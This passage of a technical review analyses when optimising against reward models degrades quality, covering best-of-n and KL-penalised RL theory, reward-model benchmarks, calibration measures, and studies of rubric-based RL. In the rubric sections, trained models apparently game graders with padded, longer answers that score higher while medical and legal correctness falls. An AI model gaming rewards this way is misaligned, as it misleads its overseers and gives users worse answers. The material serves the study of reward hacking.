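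### When bad outputs have the noisiest scores

The Gaussian result depends on the noise being equally large for good and bad outputs. Suppose instead that scores are normally distributed with mean 2 and standard deviation 1 for correct answers, and mean 0 and standard deviation 2 for wrong ones, and that half of the answers are correct. A correct answer then outscores a wrong one 81% of the time, which would be a respectable rank accuracy.

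| n | 1 | 5 | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winners that are correct | 50% | 73% | 67% | 50% | 27% | 9% |

By n = 64, selection no longer helps. By n = 1,024, a random answer is more than five times as likely to be correct as the top-scored one. This happens because answers that score above about 4.6, which make up only 0.8% of the total, are more likely to be wrong than right.

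This is an instance of a result in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026), which analyzes best-of-n by comparing the highest-scoring correct answer with the highest-scoring wrong one. Going from one candidate to two helps exactly when rank accuracy is above one half, meaning that a correct answer outscores a wrong one more than half the time. For normally distributed scores, this requires correct answers to have the higher mean. As n grows, the selected answer almost always comes from the group with the larger standard deviation, and the means matter only if the standard deviations are equal. If wrong answers have the lower mean but the larger standard deviation, quality rises at first and then falls toward zero.

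They estimate where the two highest scores draw level as

$$n^{*}=\exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

where μ and σ are the means and standard deviations of the scores of correct (c) and wrong (w) answers. For the example this gives e², or about 7, compared with an actual peak at 5. Yano and colleagues present the formula as a rough scale for the turn, not an exact optimum.

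Gui and colleagues prove the counterpart for rewards on a continuous scale. If the noise is Gaussian but its variance depends on true reward, and is largest at one particular level, the winner's true reward approaches that level as n grows. If the noise is largest for the worst outputs, best-of-n ends up choosing the worst outputs. The reason is visible in the logarithm of the probability density of a score s for an output with true reward y:

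$$-\frac{s^2}{2\sigma(y)^2}+\frac{s\,y}{\sigma(y)^2}+\text{terms that don't grow with }s$$

The term for quality grows with the score s, but the term for the size of the noise grows with s², so at extreme scores the size of the noise matters more than quality.

Yano and colleagues used six reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairings of a maths or programming problem with a language model. Correct answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. This fits the theory but doesn't establish that wrong answers dominate the top scores, because unusually low scores increase variance just as unusually high ones do. For example, a reward model that gives gibberish very low scores would make wrong answers' scores more variable without putting any near the top.

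A footnote in *Catastrophic Goodhart* gives an example in which stronger selection can make the chosen output worse even though scores are right on average at every level of quality. True rewards are standard normal. Scores are exact for outputs with true rewards below −1 or above 1, but scores for the middling outputs in between have Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2. Almost all extreme scores therefore come from middling outputs. The footnote says that as the score threshold rises, the true reward of outputs above it tends to 0. It actually tends to 1, because better middling outputs still tend to score higher. The footnote's main point stands, because the exceptional outputs are almost never selected, even though their scores are exact.

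### Why a KL penalty doesn't stop heavy-tailed errors

The KL penalty in reinforcement learning may not keep the policy away from outputs with absurdly high scores. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that if the original model's scores are heavy-tailed, policies exist with arbitrarily high average scores and arbitrarily small KL divergence from that model.

Suppose one in t³ outputs scores above t, so one in a billion scores above 1,000. Training raises the probability of a score above 1,000 to 1% and leaves everything else in proportion. The average score rises by about 10 or more, with a divergence from the original policy of 0.15 nats, which is less than that of best-of-2. Instead giving scores above 100,000 a probability of one in 10,000 raises the average by at least as much, with a divergence of only 0.0024 nats. The other 99.99% of outputs are distributed as before, so if true reward is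 bounded, its average barely changes.

This cannot happen with Gaussian scores. If the scores had a standard deviation of 1, raising the probability of a score above 1,000 to 1% would require a KL divergence of about 5,000 nats from the original distribution.

The paper also examines a simpler kind of selection that keeps every output above a score threshold. If the noise is independent and heavy-tailed, and the true rewards have a sufficiently thinner tail, average true reward returns to its starting value as the threshold rises. If the noise is independent and its tail thins out faster than any exponential, average true reward rises without limit, provided true reward has no upper bound. Gui and colleagues found the same division for best-of-n.

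The theorem about the KL penalty shows that bad policies with excellent scores exist, but not that training finds them. With a fixed penalty λ, many other policies also reach very high scores. According to the paper, score and divergence are more likely to grow together in this case, which might let true reward grow too. The paper describes a bad outcome as more likely when training holds the divergence at a fixed value. Once the average score is high, the policy can raise it further by making rare faulty outputs more extreme, and giving up some ordinary quality lowers the average very little.

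One remedy is to bound the reward, but this causes problems where extreme values are real. A trading system with capped rewards, for example, would have no incentive to avoid enormous losses. Another remedy is to limit how many times more probable any output can become. According to *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a post on the forum LessWrong, such a cap still leaves some gain in true reward when errors are heavy-tailed. Best-of-n has this kind of cap because it can make an output at most n times more probable. This is consistent with the Student's t example, where best-of-11 was correct 73% of the time and the benefit disappeared only as n, and therefore the cap, grew.

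To test whether real reward models have heavy-tailed errors, *Catastrophic Goodhart* examined the scores of two open models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The scores looked mostly light-tailed. The larger model's scores for 16,000 outputs from a Llama chat model were close to normally distributed. The paper also used an automated search to find token sequences with high scores. The best sequence was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would have required 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average score by less than 0.03.

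That result makes the heavy-tailed explanation less likely for these models, but selecting harder on their scores may still lower quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton had found that strong optimisation against learned reward models lowered true reward, which shouldn't happen if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. The paper's preferred explanation is that the errors are not independent of quality, because outputs that exploit the reward model may have features that also make them worse. On this view, the reward models fail in much the same way as the one with noisier scores for wrong answers, and a check on the tail of the scores would miss the problem.

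### Errors at the top and errors at the bottom

Reinforcement learning can also lose quality without any random noise, if the reward model simply ranks some outputs in the wrong order. Zhang and colleagues work out what this does to the ideal KL-penalised policy. They assume that the score is a fixed function f of the true reward, and that for every prompt both are spread uniformly between 0 and 1. A faulty reward model then rearranges the outputs without adding noise. The policy's average true reward is

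$$\frac{\int_0^1 f^{-1}(u)\,e^{u/\lambda}\,du}{\lambda\left(e^{1/\lambda}-1\right)}$$

Here f⁻¹(u) is the true reward of the outputs that score u, so f⁻¹ is the response curve. It is averaged with the exponential weights of the ideal policy. The KL divergence depends only on λ, so reward models with different f can all be compared at the same distance from the original model.

The table shows how much the location of an error matters by giving the average true reward of the ideal policy for three reward models. The first reverses the order of the lowest 10% of outputs, and the second reverses the order of the highest 10%. Both misorder 1% of random pairs. The third ranks everything correctly except the worst 1% of outputs, which it places at the top.

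| | All correct | Lowest 10% reversed | Highest 10% reversed | Worst 1% placed on top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank accuracy | 100% | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| 0.65 nats | 0.807 | 0.807 | 0.804 | 0.768 |
| 1.30 nats | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.890 | 0.815 |
| 2.00 nats | 0.950 | 0.950 | 0.923 | 0.779 |
| 3.17 nats | 0.985 | 0.985 | 0.915 | 0.517 |
| 10 nats | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.900 | 0.010 |

Errors at the bottom are harmless, as Zhang and colleagues conclude, because the policy almost never produces those outputs. Errors at the top cause a decline, even though rank accuracy is the same. The decline in the fourth column is mild because reversing the top 10% only swaps excellent outputs with very good ones, so true reward can't fall below 0.90. Under Zhang and colleagues' assumptions, a reversal confined to the top causes the collapse they describe only if it covers a large share of the outputs. Reversing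 the top half, for instance, would return true reward to 0.50.

The last column shows a much faster collapse caused by a much smaller group. The damage depends on how bad the outputs at the top are, as well as how many there are. A reward model does little harm if it confuses excellent answers with very good ones, but it can ruin the policy if it gives its highest scores to a few terrible answers.

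The same distinction limits the paper's other main conclusion, that correctly ranking the best outputs is enough. In a noiseless rearrangement, if the best 10% of outputs occupy the top 10% of scores in the right order, no worse output can score that high. Real scores contain noise, so two outputs of equal quality can get different scores, and a poor output can score among the best. The third reward model ranks the good outputs perfectly relative to one another but still fails because it scores bad ones above them.

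The formula still holds when the scores are noisy. The ideal policy depends only on the scores, so Q(u) can replace f⁻¹(u), and the KL divergence stays the same as long as the scores are uniform. If a fault also stretches the gaps between the highest scores, the same λ produces a larger divergence, so the comparison at equal λ is no longer fair. Converting scores to quantiles before training, as *InfAlign* does, avoids this problem.

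The assumption that true reward is uniformly distributed is harder to satisfy. It means that each step up the ranking is worth the same amount, which is seldom true in practice. For example, if answers are either right or wrong, 35% of them are right, and the reward model scores every right answer above every wrong one, then reversing the order of the top 10% does no harm, because all the answers in that group are right.

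## How often do real reward models fail among their top scores?

Theory allows a response curve to turn downward, but finding out how often this happens requires checking outputs. In recent tests of best-of-n with ordinary inputs, selecting by score rarely lowered quality except when the outputs were computer programs. Reinforcement learning against rubrics has had worse results, especially in medicine.

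### OpenAI's experiments in 2022

Gao and colleagues needed far more judgements than people could supply, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the true reward. The model labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, and they used 90,000 of these to train reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against these smaller models and measured the true reward of the results.

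True reward rose at first and later fell, both for best-of-n and for reinforcement learning. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and R for the gain in true reward. Two formulas fitted the curves well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

The values of α and β depend on the method and the reward model. A larger β means the decline starts earlier. The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and its predictions held when they tested it up to n = 60,000.

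According to the formula, quality under best-of-n peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at d = α/β, which is four times as far from the original model in nats. If quality peaked at n = 64, for example, the whole gain would disappear only at n of nearly 900,000. The corresponding ratio for reinforcement learning is e², or about 7.4.

Larger reward models and more training data both led to higher true reward and less decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Selecting from the outputs of a larger language model brought a smaller gain, but true reward peaked at almost the same divergence and the overstatement was about as large.

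Gao and colleagues also recalibrated the reward models after the experiments by rescaling their scores to fit the large model's confidence on held-out comparisons. The gap between score and true reward in their curves therefore remained after calibration on ordinary pairs. However, their true reward was a learned model, so the experiments don't measure any errors that model makes about what people want.

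Later work with the same design gives less clear evidence of how common the decline is. Khalaf and colleagues trained reward models with only 44 million parameters and used an open reward model as the true reward. With 12,600 outputs per prompt and 25% noise deliberately added to the training labels, true reward peaked and then fell in some runs. Aouad and colleagues used reward models with up to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. Their formula for the achievable gain doesn't rule out a decline if someone optimises harder than the data can support.

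### Thirteen reward models on five tasks

A learned model isn't needed as the true reward if the answers can be checked. Gui and colleagues used public data from Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a 2024 benchmark for reward models. It contains 32 outputs for each prompt, about 500 prompts for each task, and scores from many reward models. The five tasks are:

- MATH, a set of competition problems
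- GPQA, graduate-level science questions
- MMLU-Pro, multiple-choice questions in many subjects
- IFEval, prompts with precise instructions about the form of the answer
- MBPP+, short programming exercises in Python

The team calculated the tail excess for each of 13 learned reward models on each task. Tail excess here means the fraction correct among the four highest-scored outputs minus the fraction correct among all 32. It was negative in 6 of the 65 model-task combinations, all on MBPP+.

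| Reward model on MBPP+ | Rank accuracy | Tail excess | Best n | Loss by n = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus, 7 billion parameters | 0.537 | −0.014 | 2 | 0.059 |
| Skywork-Llama, 8 billion | 0.514 | −0.028 | 2 | 0.043 |
| Starling, 7 billion | 0.387 | −0.157 | 1 | 0.165 |
| InternLM2, 1.8 billion | 0.464 | −0.039 | 1 | 0.045 |
| InternLM2, 7 billion | 0.452 | −0.114 | 1 | 0.171 |
| Nemotron, 340 billion | 0.477 | −0.068 | 1 | 0.076 |

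The last column shows how much the fraction correct falls from the best budget to best-of-32. With InternLM2-7B, for example, a randomly chosen program was correct 17 percentage points more often than the highest-scored of 32. In a check on separate prompts, the benefit of a smaller budget remained statistically significant for all of the six models except Skywork-Llama and the smaller InternLM2.

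The overall failure rate of 9% is misleading because the rate was 6 in 13 for code and zero in 52 for everything else. The test could detect failures outside code, since a deliberately naive scorer based on verbosity, which the main count excludes, had a negative tail excess on all five tasks.

These failures are poor examples of a reward model that is good on average and bad at the top. Four of the six models were worse than chance overall, ranking a correct program above a wrong one less than half the time. The best budgets fit Yano and colleagues' rule about adding a second candidate. The two models with rank accuracy above one half did best at n = 2, and the other four did best at n = 1. Only Eurus had a statistically clear rise followed by a fall, and its rise ended at n = 2.

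Negative tail excess is also a strict definition of failure because it requires the top outputs to be worse than average ones. The hypothetical reward model for maths answers wouldn't count as a failure, even though the outputs it selects get worse at large n. The direct search for a rise and fall covers such cases, but it could miss a small decline.

The count changes slightly with the size of the top group. It is seven, with one GPQA combination added, if the group contains only the two highest-scored outputs, and five if it contains eight. Much rarer faults would be hard to detect with 32 outputs.

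The wrong programs with the highest scores were mostly well presented. They were about 13% longer than other wrong programs, slightly more likely to be valid Python and more often accompanied by an explanation. They were less likely to contain examples or assertions that test the code. A reward model that scores code without running it could plausibly give wrong programs high scores because they are well presented, but the comparison doesn't establish that this caused the high scores.

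### Maths with 256 answers per problem

Gui and colleagues also tested further into the upper tail. They generated 256 answers to each of 500 problems from MATH and 1,319 school-level problems from the GSM8K dataset. Three reward models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series and one called Tulu 3 scored every answer. When the input contained both the question and the answer, none of the eight combinations of reward model and dataset showed a statistically clear decline. The largest estimated decline was 0.7 percentage points.

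The team then removed the questions. Tulu 3 failed on MATH, where accuracy peaked at n = 4 and had fallen 6 points by n = 256. Removing the question had also changed the format, because the answer now appeared where the user's message normally goes. To separate the two changes, they restored the usual format and put either a placeholder or a question from a different problem in place of the original question.

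| Input to Tulu 3 | Rank accuracy | Tail excess, top 1% | Best n | Loss by n = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 0.741 | +0.054 | 64 | 0.005 |
| Answer alone | 0.581 | −0.031 | 4 | 0.060 |
| Placeholder and answer | 0.698 | +0.049 | 96 | 0.008 |
| Wrong question and answer | 0.613 | +0.023 | 16 | 0.010 |

Only the loss for the answer alone is distinguishable from zero, so the missing question can't explain the failure by itself. The unusual format probably contributed. The top-scored answers in the failing condition were shorter than the rest, so a simple preference for long answers wasn't the cause. They also had a clearly marked final result less often.

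The other three reward models didn't fail when given the answer alone, and neither did Tulu 3 on GSM8K. Even so, a formatting mistake in the scoring system could turn a reward model that works at n = 256 into one that does harm beyond n = 4.

### Rubrics and pairs of strong outputs

Medical advice and other open-ended tasks have no answer key, so some developers score outputs with rubrics. A rubric lists criteria for a particular prompt. A language model decides which criteria an output meets, and the score is the weighted share of criteria met. Zhang and colleagues tested whether these scores can distinguish between outputs that are already good.

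GPT-4.1 wrote the initial rubrics and also judged true quality. A language model then refined the rubrics by comparing two outputs and adding criteria that distinguished them. Some refinements used outputs from a good model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and others from a stronger one, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The most varied set used outputs from several strong models. The team then used reinforcement learning to train a policy from Qwen3-8B-Base on each version of the rubrics.

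The table gives the rubrics' agreement with the judge on two kinds of pairs. The strong pairs came from Qwen3-8B, a finished model, and the weak pairs from Qwen3-8B-Base. The last two columns show how often the judge preferred the trained policy to Qwen3-8B.

| Rubrics | Strong pairs | Weak pairs | Wins, health | Wins, finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 40.3% | 66.2% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| Refined on one good pair | 42.2% | 67.9% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
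| Refined on one great pair | 45.8% | 66.7% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| Refined on four great pairs | 49.2% | 68.9% | 31.4% | 48.9% |
| Refined on four great, varied pairs | 47.9% | 69.8% | 34.4% | 49.6% |

Better rubrics also delayed the decline in quality during longer training. Policies trained on the initial rubrics, or on rubrics refined with a single pair, peaked early and then declined quickly. With the varied set, quality declined only late in training.

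Zhang and colleagues counted every tie as an error, so an agreement rate of 40.3% doesn't show that the rubrics did worse than a coin toss. If 40% of the strong pairs tied and the rubrics were right about two thirds of the others, agreement would be 40%. A tie doesn't train the model toward either output, which is much less harmful than training it toward the worse one. Strong pairs are also harder to rank because the outputs are closer in quality, so some of the gap between the first two columns would probably exist for any scoring method.

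The results don't show that accuracy on strong pairs caused the improvement. The varied rubrics produced the best policy, but their agreement on strong pairs was 1.3 points lower than the previous set's. With 1,000 prompts, that difference could be chance. Agreement on weak pairs orders the five policies as well as agreement on strong pairs does, because each measure puts one neighbouring pair of rows in the wrong order.

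These figures are also hard to apply to errors among top scores. The strong pairs were strong because of the model that wrote them and were not selected for high rubric scores. The test might therefore never include a bad output that happened to satisfy nearly every criterion, although training would favour it.

### Higher rubric scores and worse answers

Training does find such outputs. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak language model (GPT-4o mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B) as the grader. They compared both graders with a panel of three newer models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). On the untrained model's medical answers, the weak grader agreed with the panel on 83% of the criteria and the strong grader on 92%.

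Every 25 training steps, the team checked the criteria that the grader had just started marking as met. With the weak grader, all three panel models rejected 39% of these new credits early in medical training and 65% by the end. In science, the share rose from 63% to 75%. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 28% across the two fields and did not trend upward. Agreement on all criteria is a different measure from errors among new credits, but 83% agreement on the original answers gave little indication of how unreliable the new credits would be.

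The errors were often simple, such as accepting an answer that contained only one of the two things a criterion required. Both graders made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, but the weak one made about seven times as many.

Even with a better grader, a policy can exploit what a rubric leaves out. After medical training with the strong grader, the panel preferred the trained model on 86% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78% when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.1 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.9 and conciseness by 2.9. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, so little of it discouraged padding or mistakes.

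Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once, but *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar reversal in three training runs per method. After a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on medical rubrics, its score on the detailed criteria of HealthBench, a medical benchmark, rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on separate criteria, written by physicians and not used in training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. These criteria assess whether the advice is right for the user. The trained model answered "My baby has a fever" with nearly 11,000 characters and met neither of the two physician criteria for that case.

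The paper attributes the result to how rubrics add up points. Correctly judging how urgently someone needs care (triage) can earn no more points than reminding them to drink water. When the researchers edited the original model's answers, naming a relevant item without explaining it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9.

They then kept every criterion word for word and changed how the grader combined them. Requiring groups of criteria to be met together raised the physician-criteria score from 26.0 to 34.9, and giving one overall score for the whole list raised it to 36.7. Making the answers 42% shorter left it at 27.1. How the grader combines criteria therefore matters, but changing it recovered less than 40% of the loss. The rubric gaps that Mahmoud and colleagues describe could account for some of the rest.

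In a comparison of four fields, scores on the held-out criteria fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. The result for science is uncertain because two judges that compared answers without a rubric disagreed. One preferred the original model in 1% of cases and the other in 90%. Both judges preferred the original model in medicine. All of these judges were language models, and no clinicians compared the answers.

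*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a larger drop in legal reasoning, where accuracy on 320 held-out examples fell by 43 percentage points as the training reward climbed. The model went from right to wrong on 141 examples and from wrong to right on only 4. Its answers became longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

These studies can't give a general failure rate because they concentrate on settings where reward hacking occurs. They also don't show where the errors fall when the original model's outputs are ranked by score. In the medical experiments of *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the trained model's answers were four times as long as the original model's, so the original model may almost never have written anything similar. Best-of-n with the same rubrics might have done much less harm.

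### Checks that only pass or fail

Some checks give no score beyond yes or no. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026), a paper about reward models that score each step of a solution, works out what such verdicts do to best-of-n. Let p be the share of outputs that are correct, a the share of wrong outputs that pass and b the share of correct outputs that fail. An output that passes is then correct with probability

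$$\frac{p\,(1-b)}{p\,(1-b)+(1-p)\,a}$$

As n grows, nearly every set of candidates includes one that passes, so the winner's accuracy settles at this value. It doesn't then fall, because the passing candidates are tied and increasing n can't make the worst of them more likely to win.

The same arithmetic applies to programs checked by incomplete tests. Suppose 1% of the programs for a hard exercise are correct and all of these pass, but 5% of the wrong ones pass too. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the expected calibration error is 0.05. With best-of-64, 98% of the winners pass but only 16% are correct, so the scores overstate the winners' accuracy by about 0.82. Selection still helps a lot, since a random program is correct only 1% of the time.

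Reinforcement learning could lose this advantage if the model learns to pass the tests without solving the exercise, because the value of a for the original model would then be a poor guide to its value for the trained one.

### Do the older results still apply?

The PPE scores and outputs date from 2024, and reward models have changed since. Size alone did not prevent failure, as Nemotron, the largest of the 13 models, failed on code while seven smaller ones had a positive tail excess. The three Skywork models in the maths experiment are from 2025 and had no clear decline up to n = 256. That is encouraging for maths, but Gui and colleagues didn't test them on code, where the older models were weak.

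The trends Gao and colleagues found suggest that larger models with more training data should withstand stronger selection. The rubric experiments partly support this. The strong grader made far fewer errors than the weak one, and in medicine it more than halved the fall in overall quality. But judges without rubrics still preferred the untrained model.

Whether a reward model fails among its top scores also depends on which language model wrote the outputs. On programs by Llama 3 8B, Eurus had a tail excess of +0.130 and lost about 1 percentage point between its best budget and n = 32. On programs by Claude 3 Haiku, its tail excess was −0.127 and it lost 18 points. The other five failing reward models also had a positive tail excess with some language models and a negative one with others. The count of 6 in 13 therefore depends on the language models tested, and a developer who switches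 to a newer language model needs to test the reward model again.

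## Which calibration measures come with a guarantee for selected cases?

A developer who tests a reward model needs a measure of calibration on the outputs that will be selected. Several candidates come from selective prediction, in which a model answers the questions it is confident about and abstains on the rest. Others come from decision theory and weather forecasting. Some have proven guarantees, but each guarantee covers a particular population of cases, which may not include the outputs that best-of-n selects.

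### Answering only when confident

A selective predictor gives an answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv, 2018) shows one for a network that sorts small photographs into 100 classes. The network misclassified about 29% of all the photographs, but only 6% of the half it was most confident about.

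The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) summarises the curve in one number. In a test with N cases, AURC is the average of the selective risks after accepting the most confident answer, the top two, and so on up to all N, so lower is better. Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets three wrong, those with its third, seventh and ninth highest confidence.

| Answers accepted | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
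|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest answer | right | right | wrong | right | right | right | wrong | right | wrong | right |
| Selective risk | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

The average of the bottom row, 0.21, is the AURC. If the three wrong answers were ranked last, the AURC would be 0.06, the lowest possible for a model with three errors in ten. The difference, 0.15, is the excess AURC, which Geifman and colleagues use to compare rankings on problems of different difficulty.

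A random order would give an AURC of 0.30 on average. If the wrong answer in third place moved up to first, AURC would rise to 0.36, which is worse than random. Rank accuracy would still be slightly above one half, because a right answer would outrank a wrong one in 11 of the 21 pairs.

Geifman and colleagues also found that training can worsen the ranking of the most confident cases. Among the 5,000 test photographs with the highest confidence, the ranking improved during the earlier part of training and then deteriorated, until the final network was one of the worst at ranking them. Among the 5,000 with the lowest confidence, it improved until the end. Their explanation is that a network learns easy cases early, and its confidence estimates for them get worse while later training concentrates on the hard ones. To correct this, they take the confidence for each photograph from an earlier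 snapshot of the network.

### How a threshold differs from best-of-n

A threshold can reject every answer to a hard question, but best-of-n always returns one. Best-of-n also compares only answers to the same question, while the same threshold applies across questions.

A score can be useful for deciding which questions' answers to accept but useless for choosing among answers to the same question, or the reverse. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on easy questions and 30% of the time on hard ones, in equal numbers, and every answer to a question gets the same score, which is higher for easy questions. Accepting the higher-scored half of the answers cuts the error rate from 40% to 10%, but best-of-n does no better than picking at random because all the candidates for a question tie. Now suppose a score does vary among answers to the same question, and each score is replaced with its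 quantile among those answers. Best-of-n returns the same answers as before, but the scores no longer show which questions are hard.

An ordinary AURC, calculated from one answer to each of many questions, may therefore be of little use for judging best-of-n. The comparison below assumes many answers to a single prompt.

### How much weight each measure gives to the top scores

Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, prove that AURC is a weighted average of the errors, with a weight that depends only on rank. For a case at quantile u of the confidence scores, the weight is

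$$\alpha(u)=-\ln(1-u)$$

An error counts towards the selective risk at every coverage high enough to include it, and it counts for more when the model has accepted fewer other answers. In a test with ten answers, the top answer has a weight of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10, or 2.93. The third has a weight of 1/3 + … + 1/10, or 1.43, and the last has 0.1. The three wrong answers in the example have weights of 1.43, 0.48 and 0.21. Adding these and dividing by ten gives 0.21 again.

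The weights average 1, so AURC is a weighted version of the ordinary error rate in which errors on high-scored cases count more. Integrating α(u) over the top fraction d of cases gives their share of the total weight, d(1 − ln d). The shares in the next table were calculated from these formulas and are not published results.

| Share of the total weight | Plain average, as in ECE | AURC | Selective risk at 10% coverage | Best-of-64 |
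|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% of scores | 10% | 33% | 100% | 99.9% |
| Top 1% | 1% | 5.6% | 10% | 47% |
| Top 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.8% | 1% | 6.2% |

AURC gives the top-scored 1% of answers more than five times the weight a plain average does, but only about as much as best-of-6 would. It can therefore hide errors that matter when selecting from more answers. Suppose one reward model gives its highest scores to the only wrong answers, which make up 1% of the total. A second model ranks a set in which 5.6% of the answers are wrong, and these are scattered at random through its ranking. Both models have an AURC of 0.056, but best-of-64 returns a wrong answer 47% of the time with the first and 5.6% of the time with the second.

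For some purposes, even AURC's weights rise too steeply with confidence. In *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration*, Zhou, Gruber and colleagues (2026) argue that the relative order of very confident cases often means little, so they train classifiers with a weight that stops rising above a chosen confidence. This makes sense when every case needs a calibrated probability, but in best-of-n the order of the highest scores determines which output the user receives.

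### The gap to an ideal selector

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot) compares a selective predictor with an ideal one that accepts all its right answers before any wrong one. If a model is right 70% of the time, the ideal selector makes no errors at any coverage up to 70%. At a higher coverage c, its accuracy is 0.7/c. The model in the ten-answer example gets five of the first seven answers right, or 71%, so its accuracy at 70% coverage is 29 percentage points below the ideal. Averaging this gap over all coverages gives the excess AURC.

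Rabanser and Papernot bound the gap by the sum of five terms:

- **Bayes noise:** some questions have no certain answer, even for a perfect model.
- **Approximation error:** the model answers less accurately than the best possible one.
- **Ranking error:** the selector accepts the wrong cases.
- **Statistical noise:** the test has a limited number of cases.
- **Remaining slack:** training was imperfect, or new cases differ from the training data.

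The bound can fail as printed and needs a small correction. Suppose a classifier always answers "yes", but "yes" is correct only 10% of the time. At 10% coverage the gap is 0.9, but the printed terms add up to only 0.1 in a large sample, because the formula for approximation error gives zero. The bound holds if approximation error instead means how far the classifier actually falls short of the best possible one, which is how Rabanser and Papernot describe it. The terms also overlap, so they don't divide the gap into separate parts.

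Recalibration matters most for the ranking error, which is

$$\varepsilon_{\text{rank}}(c)=\mathbb{E}[\eta(X)\mid X\in A_c^{*}]-\mathbb{E}[\eta(X)\mid X\in A_c]$$

Here η(x) is the probability that the model answers case x correctly, A_c is the set of cases accepted at coverage c, and A*_c is the equally large set with the highest values of η. A strictly monotone recalibration changes the threshold that produces a given coverage, but the selector accepts the same cases at that coverage. Its accuracy therefore stays the same, as does the accuracy gap between A_c and A*_c. Best-of-n also returns the same output after such a recalibration.

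Earlier studies disagreed about whether calibration helps a model abstain. One reason is that temperature scaling, a common calibration method that divides all of a classifier's raw outputs by the same number, can change how cases rank by confidence. Suppose a classifier's top class leads its only serious alternative by 1 point on one photograph, and leads ten alternatives by 3.5 points each on another. Its confidence is 73% on the first and 77% on the second. Halving the raw outputs changes these to 62% and 37%, which reverses the order. If a reward model gives each output a single score, rather than one score per class, dividing its scores by a constant can't reorder the outputs.

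In tests with three image classifiers, Rabanser and Papernot found that temperature scaling consistently lowered ECE but left the gap largely unchanged. Averaging the predictions of five separately trained networks, which reorders the cases, reduced the gap most. To test for remaining ranking error, they suggest training a second model to predict from the input whether the first one will be right. If the second model identifies mistakes better than the first model's confidence does, a better ranking is possible.

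The gap grew when the test images differed from the training data, for example when cancer scans came from a different hospital. Reinforcement learning creates a similar shift, because the trained policy's outputs differ from the original model's.

### Calibration among the accepted cases

AURC and the gap measure ranking, so neither shows whether the scores of accepted cases are honest. Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022), in *Calibrated Selective Classification*, define a condition that does. Write A = 1 if the selector accepts a case. The scores are selectively calibrated if

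$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid S=s,\;A=1]=s$$

for every score s that occurs among the accepted cases. The selective calibration error is the average size of the departure from this condition, again among accepted cases only. Fisch and colleagues also define versions that square the gaps or take the largest.

The main example is a model that estimates a patient's risk of lung cancer from a scan. If a patient has a 30% risk, the prediction "no cancer" will probably be right, but the doctor needs to know that the risk is 30%. The selector therefore rejects cases where the risk estimate is unreliable, even if the model could predict the outcome correctly.

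At any required coverage, some selector provably gives a calibration error no higher than the original. In the invented table of maths answers, which has an ECE of 0.0154, a selector could lower the error to 0.0115 by rejecting the answers with the top 1% of scores. Best-of-n mostly picks the answers this selector would reject.

Fisch and colleagues trained a separate network as the selector, distorting its training data to prepare it for unfamiliar cases. Averaged over coverage levels, the calibration error of the predictions it kept was 18% to 25% lower than with simpler selectors, such as those that keep the most confident predictions.

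*Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) describes selective calibration as less strict than ordinary calibration because it applies only to accepted inputs. That is true if acceptance depends only on the score, but Somani and colleagues showed that it is not true if acceptance also depends on other information about the outcome. In the earlier example of easy and hard prompts, the selective calibration error among best-of-16 winners is 0.05, although the overall ECE is zero.

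Selective calibration error also applies to best-of-n if the winning output counts as the accepted one. The winners' average overstatement can't exceed their selective calibration error, because positive and negative gaps can cancel in the average overstatement but not in the selective calibration error. This guarantee applies only to the prompts, language model and n used in the test.

It also doesn't prevent quality loss, because correcting the reported scores can reduce the selective calibration error to zero without changing which outputs are selected.

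### Reaching a chosen error rate

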